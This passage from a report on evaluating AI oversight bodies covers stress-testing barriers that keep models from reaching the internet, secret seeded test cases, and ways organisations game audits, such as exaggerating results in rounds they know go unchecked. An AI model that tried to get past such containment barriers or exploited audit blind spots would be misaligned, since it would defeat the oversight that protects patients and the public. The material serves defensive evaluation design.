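A record with no escapes is more informative if the evaluator also tests each barrier separately. Suppose three barriers stand between a model and the internet. In 10,000 tests, models get past the first barrier 50 times and past the second in five of those 50, and the third barrier stops all five. Even with no escapes, the risk per test could be as high as 3 in 10,000. The near misses alone barely lower that upper estimate, because the third barrier was tested only five times and could fail almost half the time.

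Suppose the evaluator deliberately puts models past the first two barriers 300 times, in a secure copy of the system, and the third barrier holds every time. Its failure rate is then probably below 1 percent. Multiplying this by the five in 10,000 tests that got past the first two barriers gives a risk of about 5 in a million, 60 times lower than the original bound. The true bound is somewhat higher, because this calculation treats the rate of five in 10,000 as exact. The result also depends on the staged attempts being as clever as real ones, and a more capable model would need new tests.

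### Preventing boards from learning the test

If an evaluator uses the same cases for years, members will recognise them or train for them. To prevent this, the evaluator can keep most cases secret, retire them after use and write new ones. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools, so that they could adjust the tools without tuning them to every test model. Similarly, a board could practise on published cases and be tested on unpublished ones.

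Members also behave differently when they know a case is invented. Completely covert tests avoid this but can destroy trust. According to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*, the board that approved GAO's fake protocol in 2009 called it a fraud that broke federal and state law, and its chief executive said the board was legally obliged to report it. AI boards could instead agree in advance to receive unmarked dummy cases, as the English committees did, as long as someone steps in before a real team acts on a decision about an invented case.

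Learning the test can be useful. If members study published cases and get better at spotting inflated accuracy figures, patients benefit. But members may learn to recognise the cases rather than the flaws. The evaluator can detect this by comparing their scores on old and new cases.

### Gaming the outcome measures

Organisations can also improve their reported numbers without reducing harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a regulated company that reports on itself over 12 rounds while an auditor checks some of the rounds. If the company knows which rounds the auditor will check, it can report honestly in those and exaggerate by five percentage points in the rest without the auditor finding a discrepancy.

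This trick stops working if the auditor picks the rounds at random and keeps them secret. With four such audits in 12 months, a company that misreports in three of the months has about a 75 percent chance of facing an audit in at least one of them.

Companies can also hide exaggeration in small samples. When a company reports a rate of around 50 percent based on 1,000 cases, the auditor's usual margin for chance is about three percentage points, so a five-point exaggeration stands out. With 100 cases, the margin is nearly ten points, and the same exaggeration could pass as chance. Burnat and Davidson therefore test a minimum sample size. They also model a company that calculates its result in five defensible ways and reports the best. With the amount of variation they assume, this makes the result look nearly five points better on average, so the evaluator should fix the method before anyone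 sees the data. The simulations show how such tricks work, but not how often real companies use them.

Hospitals and boards can also game measures of harm. A hospital can record an AI error as a staff error, discourage reports, or leave a dangerous tool off the inventory. A board can produce an excellent safety record by refusing everything. The best protection is to publish pairs of measures that are hard to improve together by cheating, such as the detection rate and the false alarm rate, or the number of incidents and the share of staged incidents that staff reported. Staff will also report more honestly if their pay and promotion don't depend on incident totals.

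### Whether it is ethical to withhold review

It would be wrong to leave a dangerous system without review so that researchers can count the people it harms. Those affected would bear the risk, usually without having been asked. An evaluator also can't withhold review that the law requires.

Staggered introduction is easier to defend when a board, like OSHA, cannot examine everything at once, since some systems must wait anyway. Choosing the next system by lottery would probably prevent less harm than always choosing the most dangerous one, but restricting the lottery to systems of similar risk avoids most of that loss.

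The argument fails if the board has time to review every system immediately, because delaying review would then expose people to risk purely for the sake of the study. The evaluator should instead randomise only an addition to the ordinary review, such as a check after three months.

Even a fair lottery needs safeguards. An evaluator who discovers a serious danger in a waiting system has to report it at once, although this will make the two groups more alike and reduce the measured benefit. People independent of both the board and the evaluator should check the results during the study and end it early if review is clearly preventing serious harm. They should also be able to stop it if review is causing harm by delaying useful tools.

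### Rights and legitimacy

A police tool that secretly tracks peaceful protesters may never injure anyone, but a good committee should still object to it.

Some seeded cases should therefore violate people's rights without causing any injury, and the evaluator should report the detection rate for these separately. The evaluator can also ask people affected by a system whether they knew about it and whether they could challenge its decisions. Adding the answers to the injury count would be a mistake, because a board could then make up for violating privacy by preventing a few more accidents.

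Some people value a board because it gives the public a say, whether or not it reduces injuries. That is a good reason to have one, but an evaluator can also test whether the public does get a say. Oswald and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume a data ethics committee will increase trust in police AI, especially among vulnerable groups. Community representatives told the researchers they worried about lacking the technical knowledge to contribute. An evaluator could check how often such members speak at meetings and whether what they say changes the advice.

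### Who should run the evaluation

The board should keep its own log, but a separate evaluator should write the seeded cases, choose the samples and calculate the results. The evaluator should not depend on the board, or on the organisation the board oversees, for future work, and should have a contractual right to publish unfavourable findings.

Two of the West Midlands researchers belonged to the committee they studied. To try to limit bias, the team had colleagues who did not belong to it choose the interviewees from the committee and the police, and analyse their interviews. This precaution was sensible for a study of how the committee worked, and insiders probably helped to secure access, but the same precaution would not be enough for a test that could show the committee to be useless.

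Letting organisations choose their own evaluator is also risky. Kutz reported that GAO, in the same investigation as the fake protocol, invented an ethics board with no medical expertise and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board a protocol for human trials involving invasive surgery. A developer that wants an easy evaluation may take just as little care in choosing its evaluator. A regulator or a common fund could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to all the organisations involved.

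Lack of money has been an obstacle to testing ethics boards. An expert and a federal official told GAO that little funding was available for research on the boards' effectiveness, and SACHRP called for grants to find the best methods. In tests of AI oversight bodies, writing the seeded cases would be a large part of the cost, so hospitals or police forces that share them would each pay much less.

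### What to publish

An annual report should begin with how many AI systems the organisation uses and how many of them the board reviewed. It should then give detection and false alarm rates by type and severity of flaw, with the number of test cases behind each rate. It should separate recommended changes that the evaluator has confirmed from those that the team has only reported, and list the cases where managers overruled the board. It should also report incidents and near misses with a measure of exposure, and delays with an estimate of what people lost by waiting.

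The organisation should publish its definitions and planned analysis before the evaluation starts. It can withhold patients' details, unrepaired security weaknesses and seeded cases that are still in use, and release those cases once it retires them. If a developer considers even its totals too sensitive to publish, the evaluator should at least be able to publish whether each safeguard met a target the developer announced in advance.
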